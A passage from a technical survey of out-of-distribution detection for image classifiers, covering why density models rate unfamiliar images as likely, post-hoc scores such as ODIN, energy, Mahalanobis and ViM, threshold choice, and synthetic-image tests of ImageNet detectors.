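| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 58.2% | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 45.8% | 86.3% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 68.9% | 93.1% |
| Static | 100% | 100% | 100% |

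The correction helps least with near-OOD pictures such as CIFAR-100. The 73.6% AUROC for CIFAR-100 may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared each set with the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and in that comparison CIFAR-10's own test pictures got 61.8% when they should get 50%. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

The choice of compressor also matters. The AUROC for SVHN was 78.7% with PNG and 97.4% with JPEG2000. When the training images were clothing and the unfamiliar ones were digits, JPEG2000 had the lowest AUROC, at 49.3%, while FLIF, a newer format, reached 99.7%.

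### Backgrounds

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the higher likelihoods of unfamiliar images to their backgrounds. A PixelCNN++ adds up one term per pixel to get an image's log-likelihood, so a large, easily predicted background can outweigh the object. In their model trained on clothing images, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and MNIST digit images are mostly black.

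They therefore trained a second model, p₀, on copies of the training pictures in which random values replaced some of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects' shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value marks a picture as unfamiliar. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and only the object counts.

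The ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for digits against clothing, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. On DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, where the share of the letters G and C affects the likelihood much as the background does in images, AUROC rose only from 62.6% to 75.5%. The method needs the right amount of noise, which Ren and colleagues chose using other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) repeated the method with a simpler PixelCNN++ and got slightly lower AUROCs.

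Both corrections can make detection worse where plain likelihood already worked. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared them on a VAE trained on images of clothing. On MNIST digits, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 16.5%, while the complexity correction reached 93.2% and the likelihood ratio 86.4%. But plain likelihood detected static perfectly, and the complexity correction reduced its AUROC to 49.0%. The likelihood ratio reduced AUROC on SVHN from 99.8% to 54.6%. Subtracting a general estimate offsets the high likelihood of simple images, but it can also offset the low likelihood that identifies complex images as unfamiliar.

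### Neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined how flows give simple pictures a high likelihood. Each layer in a flow such as Glow leaves part of the picture unchanged and uses it to predict the rest. The layer subtracts the prediction, multiplies what is left by a scale factor, and adds the logarithm of that factor to the volume term.

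Accurate predictions therefore raise the likelihood. If a prediction is wrong by 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by 10 and still get a value of 1, which is likely under the Gaussian. This adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the volume term. If the prediction is wrong by only 0.01, the layer can multiply the error by 100, which adds 4.6.

In many layers, the unchanged pixels are next to the ones to be predicted, so the flow can predict well by learning that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. This is true of clothing, faces and house numbers alike. Neighbouring pixels are especially similar in large plain areas, which also explains the effects of simplicity and background. Lu and colleagues later found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 pictures follows the volume term almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.9975.

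Kirichenko and colleagues tested their account by forcing the prediction network to pass information through a narrow layer, which made it harder for the flow's layers to copy from neighbouring pixels. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, but one trained on CelebA still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

Training the flows on the 1,792 features that an ImageNet classifier computes from the pixels, instead of on the pixels themselves, helped more. Flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA detected the other datasets almost perfectly, and a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN with an AUROC of 73%. The switch to features reduced the number of dimensions by less than half, so high dimension alone cannot explain the original failure. Flows also gave familiar data the higher likelihood on tables of measurements, and *Why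 Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the reversal as rare in tables.

Training does not prevent a density model from rating unfamiliar images as more likely, for the same reason that it does not determine how a classifier labels static. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training data, a second model can give each training image the same likelihood as the first does while giving the other images densities as high as one likes. Very small regions around the training images contain almost none of the total probability, so the second model can move the rest elsewhere without changing the training loss.

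### Density depends on the scale

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Density is probability per unit of volume, so storing the same images on a different scale changes their density.

Suppose a one-pixel picture has brightness x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the dark picture looks more unusual. Storing x⁴ instead of x keeps the same information but changes the density to 1/(2x²). The density is now 50 for the dark picture and about 0.6 for the bright one, so the bright picture looks more unusual. Storing x² makes the density 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate any pictures.

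Le Lan and Dinh show that such changes of scale can produce any ranking of the pictures, even for a perfect model and in any number of dimensions. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

### An error too small to notice

Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero on any scale. They think it reasonable to assume that the source of CIFAR-10's photographs would never produce a picture of a house number. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero density, and likelihood would detect them perfectly. They conclude that the models are wrong, although they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption.

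A very small error can make a density model rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, split evenly, each of them has a probability of one in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. The average log-likelihood of the familiar images falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images the model generates are still familiar. With just 100 unfamiliar images, an error of 0.01% is enough to rank them above the familiar ones, and the model would generate an unfamiliar image only once in 10,000 tries on average.

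The example applies to real datasets only if the unfamiliar images occupy a much smaller region than the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible for simple images, because there are far more ways to fill an image with texture than with smooth areas. They also show that a PixelCNN++ can be trained to give a known set of unfamiliar images a low likelihood without reducing the likelihood of familiar ones. Good solutions therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

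Even so, Zhang and colleagues prove that for every score there is some foreign source that it detects no better than guessing would. For instance, one can move every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The samples then look very different but have the same densities as before.

Misestimation explains how a good model can fail, but not why the error favours simple pictures. Lu and colleagues investigated this by training models on a single complex picture, the CIFAR-10 photograph that several models had rated least likely. A Glow model trained this way still ranked simple test pictures highest, and its ranking correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with that of a model trained on the full dataset. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++.

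Having seen many simple pictures therefore doesn't fully explain the preference. In iGPT it appears only with training, since the rankings from an untrained and a trained copy had a correlation of just 0.03. The corresponding correlation for Glow was 0.48. Neighbouring pixels may be the main reason for the preference in flows such as Glow, but Lu and colleagues found the same preference in very different networks and regard its general cause as an open question.

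### Diffusion models

One of those networks was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can generate new ones from pure noise. The likelihoods it assigned to CIFAR-10 pictures had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the pictures' simplicity, measured by JPEG file size.

Models that generate better pictures are not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained flows of several sizes on CelebA and found no strong link between a model's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. A Diffusion Transformer, a much newer type of generator, could also fail badly. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes densities from a compressed representation instead of pixels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, one of its density scores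 had an FPR95 of 54.1% on SVHN and an average of 56.6% on far-OOD pictures.

Diffusion models also offer scores other than likelihood. A common one adds noise to a picture, removes it with the model and measures how much the result differs from the original. But *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) points out that a model may restore unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones, or better. *EigenScore* (2025) found a similar reversal in the size of the noise the model predicts, which was smaller for SVHN than for the familiar pictures.

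*EigenScore* instead uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix to measure how uncertain the model is about the clean picture behind the noise. Javid and colleagues keep the restoration error but combine it with a measure of how sensitive the network's intermediate features are. Their method raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods and needed less computation.

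Other methods combine a diffusion model with a classifier. *TASTE* (2026) uses the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which density rises fastest, taken at noise level 50 of 1,000. The estimate becomes unstable at lower levels and contains less information about the data at higher ones.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) estimates the joint likelihood of a picture and the label a classifier gives it. In one test, the training data contained every CIFAR-10 class except trucks. The classifier was rarely overconfident in a wrong class. When it did confidently mislabel a truck, the joint likelihood was much lower than for pictures it confidently labelled correctly.

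## How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

A detector can compute a familiarity score from the features, logits or probabilities that a trained classifier already produces, so it doesn't need a separate density model. A post-hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged. In the formulas below, h is the feature vector, z_k is the logit of class k, K is the number of classes, and a higher score S means a more familiar picture.

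### Softmax confidence

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max_k p(class k)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a baseline score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. The score requires no data except some familiar images to set the threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

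Noise was one of the first unfamiliar inputs tested. An MNIST network gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, higher than the 86% it gave to real digits that it misread. Most real digits scored higher still, so confidence separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%. For uniform noise, where every brightness is equally likely, the AUROC was 99%. Even a confidence of 91% can therefore be low for a particular network, and a detector needs only the ranking of the scores.

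Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) found in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that a network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 99.2% of Gaussian noise images at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, although AUROC was 84.3%. Both figures can hold if nearly all the noise images get about the same confidence, lower than that of most photographs but higher than that of the lowest 5%. A network of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 accepted only 0.3% of the noise images.

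### ODIN

Liang and colleagues changed the confidence score in two ways and called the result ODIN. They first divide the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000. Temperature cannot cure overconfidence far from the data, but it can change which pictures rank higher. At a large T, the confidence is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

ODIN ranks pictures by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, while ordinary confidence depends mainly on how far the top logit exceeds the next-highest ones. For example, logits of (8, 6, 0) and (2.7, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 88%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 1,000 changes these confidences to 33.44% and 33.39%, so ODIN ranks the first picture higher.

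The second change moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log p_max(x; T))

ODIN then scores the altered picture x̃. The alteration is the reverse of the fast gradient sign method. It can raise the confidence more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. It requires an extra backward pass through the network for every picture.

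On a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN cut FPR95 on cropped ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. With ODIN, no network in the main tests accepted more than 1% of the noise images. However, Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 pictures from that set. Users seldom have such samples in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning pictures hardly matters.

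Later results for ODIN were less favourable. For the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tuned each detector on OOD pictures from classes that did not appear in the test. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC on near-OOD pictures was 82.9%, against 88.0% for the classifier's confidence alone. They also dropped two of ODIN's original test sets, made of shrunken photographs, because visible artefacts made those pictures too easy to detect.

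### Maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skipped the softmax and used the largest logit as the score:

S(x) = max_k z_k

In one study, scoring inputs by their maximum logit beat earlier methods on all the large-scale tasks, which included pictures with several labels and scenes in which the detector had to locate the unfamiliar object. One likely reason is that similar classes split the network's confidence without lowering the maximum logit. If a network gives two breeds a logit of 10 for a photograph of a husky, and every other class far less, its confidence is only 50%, but the maximum logit is still 10, reflecting plenty of evidence for a dog.

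The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes:

S(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Its negative is called the energy, a term from physics. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the general form of the energy with a temperature T, −T log Σ exp(z_k/T). The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so the confidence depends only on the difference between two numbers that might each be informative.

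| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51 | 1 | 1.68 |
| (11, 10.5, 10) | 0.51 | 11 | 11.68 |

The last row adds 10 to each logit in the row above it. The confidence stays at 0.51, but the energy score rises from 1.68 to 11.68. A detector based on confidence ranks the picture with logits (4, 1, 0) as the most familiar, while one based on energy or the maximum logit ranks the picture with logits (11, 10.5, 10) first.

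Training does not determine which detector is right, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities and does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits. The energy score adds that level to the confidence. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out the usual justification for the score, which treats exp(z_k) as proportional to the joint probability of the picture and class k, so that the score equals log p(x) plus a constant. Ordinary training does nothing to make the logits fit this interpretation. If the score works in practice, it is more likely because unknown objects activate fewer features and so tend to have lower logits.

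Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that on a CIFAR-10 network, energy lowered the average FPR95 by 18.03 percentage points compared with confidence. In one of their examples, a familiar picture and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The advantage almost disappeared in OpenOOD v1.5, where energy's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.5 points higher than confidence's on far-OOD pictures and 0.4 points lower on near-OOD ones.

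### Distances between features

The last layer of ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, which discards some information. Other detectors compare a picture's features directly with those of the training pictures, so they need the training set or at least statistics from it.

The Mahalanobis detector, which dates from 2018, stores the average feature vector μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

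M_k(x) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

S(x) = −min_k M_k(x)

The matrix Σ makes the distance depend on how much the features normally vary. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within a class. A difference of 0.5 from the class average adds 0.25 to the distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

The method assumes that the features of every class form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) that this may not hold in a deep network. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, the detector's AUROC is 55.4%, barely better than guessing.

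The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for pictures that are unusual in ways unrelated to class. It fits another bell-shaped cloud to all the training pictures together, ignoring their labels, and subtracts the distance M_0 to that cloud:

S(x) = −min_k (M_k(x) − M_0(x))

An oddly lit photograph of a known dog might be at distance 60 from its class and 80 from the general cloud, while an unknown animal in ordinary light is at distance 55 from the nearest class and 57 from the general cloud. The distance to the nearest class alone ranks the unknown animal as more familiar. Subtracting that distance from the distance to the general cloud gives a relative score of 20 for the dog and 2 for the unknown animal, which correctly ranks the dog as more familiar. The likelihood ratio for density models cancels out backgrounds in a similar way. On near-OOD pictures for ImageNet, the subtraction raises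 AUROC from 55.4% to 77.0%. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version by Müller and Hein, also rescales each feature vector to length 1.

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It rescales all the feature vectors to length 1, stores those of the training pictures, and measures the distance from the new picture's vector u to the k-th closest stored vector u_(k):

S(x) = −‖u − u_(k)‖

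The detector needs no labels, but it has to store feature vectors from the training pictures and search them for each new picture. For ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet training set, the vectors take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Zhang and colleagues add that the stored features are open to privacy attacks.

The distance also treats all differences in the features alike, whether or not they matter for the class. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested twelve detectors on three ImageNet networks. The nearest-neighbour detector had the highest average AUROC on close-ups of textures, 93.7%. On SSB-hard, a large set of photographs from classes closely related to ImageNet's, it scored only 57.5%, compared with 70.9% for plain confidence.

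### ViM

ViM combines features with logits. The features of familiar pictures vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which the user finds from unlabelled training pictures. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is its residual r. ViM turns the length of the residual into a logit for an extra class, which amounts to "none of these":

v(x) = α‖r‖

S(x) = −exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

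The constant α makes the average v on training pictures equal to their average top logit. For a picture with logits (4, 1, 0), a residual that gives v = 4 puts the extra class's share at 48%, and a residual 50% longer gives v = 6 and a share of 87%. Again, only the order of the scores matters, so it is not a problem that 48% would be absurd as a probability for a familiar picture.

ViM thus adds a "none of the known classes" option, which an ordinary softmax lacks, without retraining. It can miss unknown classes that resemble known ones. For example, an unknown seal's fur, flippers and whiskers may produce features along the same directions as those of a known sea lion, leaving only a short residual. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ViM's AUROC is 92.7% on far-OOD images but 72.1% on near-OOD ones, where softmax confidence reaches 76.0%.

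### Clipping the features

ReAct leaves the energy formula alone and changes the features that enter it. It replaces every feature above a ceiling c with c, then computes the logits as usual:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(w_k · min(h, c) + b_k)

Here w_k and b_k are the last layer's weights and offset for class k. The idea is that an unfamiliar picture's high logits sometimes come from a few abnormally large features. If a class's logit is simply the sum of three features, a familiar picture with features (1, 1, 1) gets a logit of 3, and an unfamiliar one with (0.1, 0.1, 6) gets 6.2. With a ceiling of c = 1.5 on each feature, the familiar picture's logit stays at 3 and the unfamiliar one's drops to 1.7. The user needs only a sample of familiar pictures to choose c, which is typically set so that about 90% of their feature values fall below it.

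Two later methods, ASH and SCALE, change the features more heavily. ASH removes many of them and adjusts the rest, while SCALE multiplies them by a factor that depends on the picture. Both methods work very well on ResNet-50, but they depend on how a particular network distributes its activity. ASH's AUROC on far-OOD pictures for ImageNet is 95.7% with ResNet-50. For two transformers, Yahiaoui and colleagues list 51.6% with ViT-B/16 and 44.6% with Swin-T, where random guessing would score 50%. Pasarkar and Dieng trace the problem to an assumption behind SCALE that familiar pictures activate the features more strongly on average, which need not be true of transformers.

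### Training on known outliers

If the user can retrain the network, there is a more direct approach. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds pictures from outside the known classes to the training set and penalises confident answers on them. The training loss becomes

average of −log p(correct class) on familiar pictures + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(class k) on outliers

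where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when all classes get equal probability. With three classes the minimum is ln 3, or 1.10. Logits of (4, 1, 0) on an outlier cost 2.40, and logits of (1, 0.5, 0) cost 1.18. After training, the detector can simply use the confidence. Developers can also use outliers to train the energy score, as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes, by widening the gap in energy between them and familiar pictures.

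CEDA and ACET apply a similar penalty to noise, but this did little to help detect photographs of unknown objects. Real photographs work better as outliers, provided they resemble the inputs the network will later receive. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. On near-OOD pictures, AUROC rose from 80.3% for plain confidence to 88.3%, the highest of the methods they tested. However, one of the two near-OOD test sets consisted of small ImageNet pictures from other classes. On far-OOD pictures such as digits and textures, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

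With 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and the other 800 as outliers, the method raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on familiar pictures fell by about half a point in each of these tests. Zhang and colleagues did not try the method with all 1,000 classes as the known ones, because suitable outliers that don't overlap with the test pictures are hard to find.

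### Detectors that need only class names

CLIP and similar image-text models turn both pictures and captions into vectors of length 1, so a user can build a classifier by typing in class names. If u is the vector of the picture and t_k that of the name of class k, the logit is their similarity divided by a temperature τ:

z_k = (u · t_k)/τ

The basic detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses the softmax confidence of these logits. It needs no training pictures from the user. The model's web training data probably included many of the "unfamiliar" objects, so OOD here means outside the list of names.

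MCM inherits the main flaw of softmax confidence. Suppose a fur seal has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion", 0.25 to "otter" and 0.20 to "dog". With τ = 0.01, the logits are 30, 25 and 20, and the confidence in "sea lion" is 99.3%. The NegLabel method therefore adds names from outside the list, called negative labels, and measures how much of the total falls on the known classes:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(z_k) / (Σ_known exp(z_k) + Σ_negative exp(z_m))

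If "fur seal" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.33, the score drops from 100% to 5%. If "fur seal" is missing, the other negative labels may not match the picture well enough to lower the score much.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an unusually hard test for detectors. They examined 2,597 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that a relabelling project had not assigned to any class, and confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. The people who labelled ImageNet had already mistaken these pictures for members of its classes. The pictures also come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in photographic style.

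| Negative labels | Average FPR95 over eight image-text models |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven logit scores for each model) | 77.8% |
| Words from a dictionary, chosen to be unlike the class names | 74.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each class, written by a GPT model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

NegLabel usually takes its list from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the words least similar to the known classes, so it probably discards "fur seal". The close relatives worked much better, although a GPT model had also helped the annotators identify the pictures, which may have slightly favoured its lists. No user could know the true names in advance, but the last row shows that the models' features already separate most of these pictures and that current methods lack the right words.

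### Near and far in the current standings

The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
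| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

No post-hoc detector is best on every benchmark. Nearest neighbours has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 but the second worst on ImageNet. In the last two columns, ReAct improves on plain confidence by 8.4 points on far-OOD pictures but only 1.4 on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because researchers designed and tested most methods on far-OOD pictures.

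Changing the training images can improve detection as much as changing the scoring method. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised the ASH detector's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark.

Newer detectors have raised both figures, but the gap remains. With the same ResNet-50, SCALE reaches 96.5% on far-OOD pictures and 81.4% on near-OOD ones. At the FPR95 threshold, it still accepts 59.8% of near-OOD pictures, compared with 16.5% of far-OOD ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues record the range of each feature over small groups of training pictures and count how many of a new picture's features fall outside those ranges. Their detector is slightly worse than SCALE on ResNet-50 but has the best near-OOD results of the methods they compare on the two transformers, at 82.3% and 83.0%.

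Pasarkar and Dieng measure how much a new picture would increase the diversity of each class's features. Averaged over ResNet-50 and the two transformers, their method's FPR95 was between 12.9% and 30.3% on the three far-OOD sets. It was 47.1% on NINCO, the hand-checked set by Bitterwolf and colleagues, and 76.1% on SSB-hard. They tuned the detectors on Gaussian noise instead of real OOD photographs, which any user could do, but they concede that noise may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives. On ResNet-50, their method took 0.78 milliseconds per picture, including the classifier, while a relative version of Mahalanobis++ took 64.66.

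Larger networks do better on most of these tests. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a transformer with 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and reported the best result for each test set.

| Test set | Lowest FPR95 with EVA02-L |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| Varied objects (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet pictures (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% |

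These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user cannot pick the best detector after seeing the results. SSB-hard is also a problem because its classes come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which EVA02-L was trained before it learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network had therefore probably been trained on labelled examples of many of the "unknown" classes. Even so, on the mislabelled pictures no combination of eight classifiers and 21 detectors got below 64.4%. With 655 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of just under four points, which is far too small to explain the difference.

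Image-text detectors have a similar gap. A method from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an FPR95 of 18.2% on textures and 60.9% on NINCO. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method accepts 0.00% of handwritten digits but 37.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-100.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) still describes post-hoc detectors as highly effective on far-OOD images and weaker on near-OOD ones. It explains that near-OOD images activate much the same features as the known classes, so a score based on the overall spread of features does little to separate the two. It proposes adding a second score that describes the variation within each class. Detectors that succeed on the usual far-OOD sets may still fail on stranger inputs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme-OOD" tier, and retunes existing detectors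 for each benchmark because most of these detectors were developed on natural photographs.

### Setting the threshold

The standard way to choose a threshold needs no OOD pictures. The user scores 1,000 held-out familiar pictures and sets the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. This fixes the share of familiar pictures the detector will reject, but not the share of OOD pictures it will catch.

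One in twenty is a lot when OOD pictures are rare. Suppose that a system receives 100,000 pictures and one in a thousand is OOD. There are then 100 OOD pictures and 99,900 familiar ones, and the detector rejects 4,995 of the familiar ones by mistake. If a share d of all pictures is OOD, and the detector catches a share c of those while wrongly rejecting a share r of the familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are real = dc / (dc + (1 − d)r)

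| Detector at 95% acceptance | OOD pictures caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| SCALE, far-OOD pictures | 83 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Softmax confidence, near-OOD pictures | 34 | 4,995 | 0.7% |

Even a detector that catches every OOD picture is wrong in 98% of its alarms. If a person needs one minute to check an alarm, checking SCALE's alarms takes about 85 hours, or roughly an hour for each OOD picture found. If OOD pictures are more common, making up one picture in twenty, 47% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

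A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more OOD pictures. If the scores of familiar and OOD pictures follow two bell curves with equal spread, SCALE's far-OOD AUROC of 96.5% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 18%, close to the measured 16.5%. Accepting 99.9% of familiar pictures would cut false alarms from 4,995 to about 100, but the same curves suggest that the detector would catch only about 30 of the 100 OOD pictures. About 23% of its alarms would then be real. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed picture is compared with a false alarm, which FPR95 and AUROC don't measure.

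FPR95 and AUROC are unaffected by the share of OOD pictures, so both can look excellent even when most alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages the share of alarms that are real across thresholds. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of pictures it is meant to find. Their MNIST network misread 1.69% of digits, and when they used its confidence to find those errors, AUROC was 97% but AUPR was only 48%.

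The rejection rate of one in twenty also holds only while familiar pictures resemble those used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and a newly collected test set, all showing known classes, to the familiar ImageNet pictures. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. A threshold set on clean photographs would therefore probably reject more than one in twenty of the added pictures.

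## Testing ImageNet detectors on black, white and noise images

The benchmark rankings are based on photographs, so they do not measure how a detector handles the black frame from a camera with its lens cap on. To test this, Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, in addition to a hand-checked set of photographs. They call the synthetic sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on their code.

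| Kind of picture | Tests |
|---|---|
| One colour throughout | Black; white; random greys; random colours |
| Bands | Three bands in random colours; three bands with red, green and blue each fully on or off; 4 to 20 horizontal stripes; 4 to 20 vertical stripes |
| Static | Evenly distributed values; values from a bell curve around mid-grey; values fully on or off; the shuffled pixels of an ImageNet photograph |
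| Blurred static | Three versions with different colour ranges; blurred shuffled photographs; soft-edged blobs |

Each test has 400 pictures, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet photographs. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over all the results would hide them. Their best detector had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over 64 classes of photographs. Adding black pictures as a 65th class would have raised the average only to 28.6%, even if the detector had accepted every one of them.

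The tests combined eleven detectors with 26 ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 87.2%. Fourteen of the classifiers were first trained on a larger dataset, then on ImageNet.

### Which detectors accepted a black frame

The table gives the percentage of pictures accepted in seven of the tests. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Greys | Horizontal stripes | Blurred static | On-off static | Single colours |
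|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 24.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 41.2 | 0.5 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 | 2.8 |
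| Pretrained ViT, softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained ViT, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
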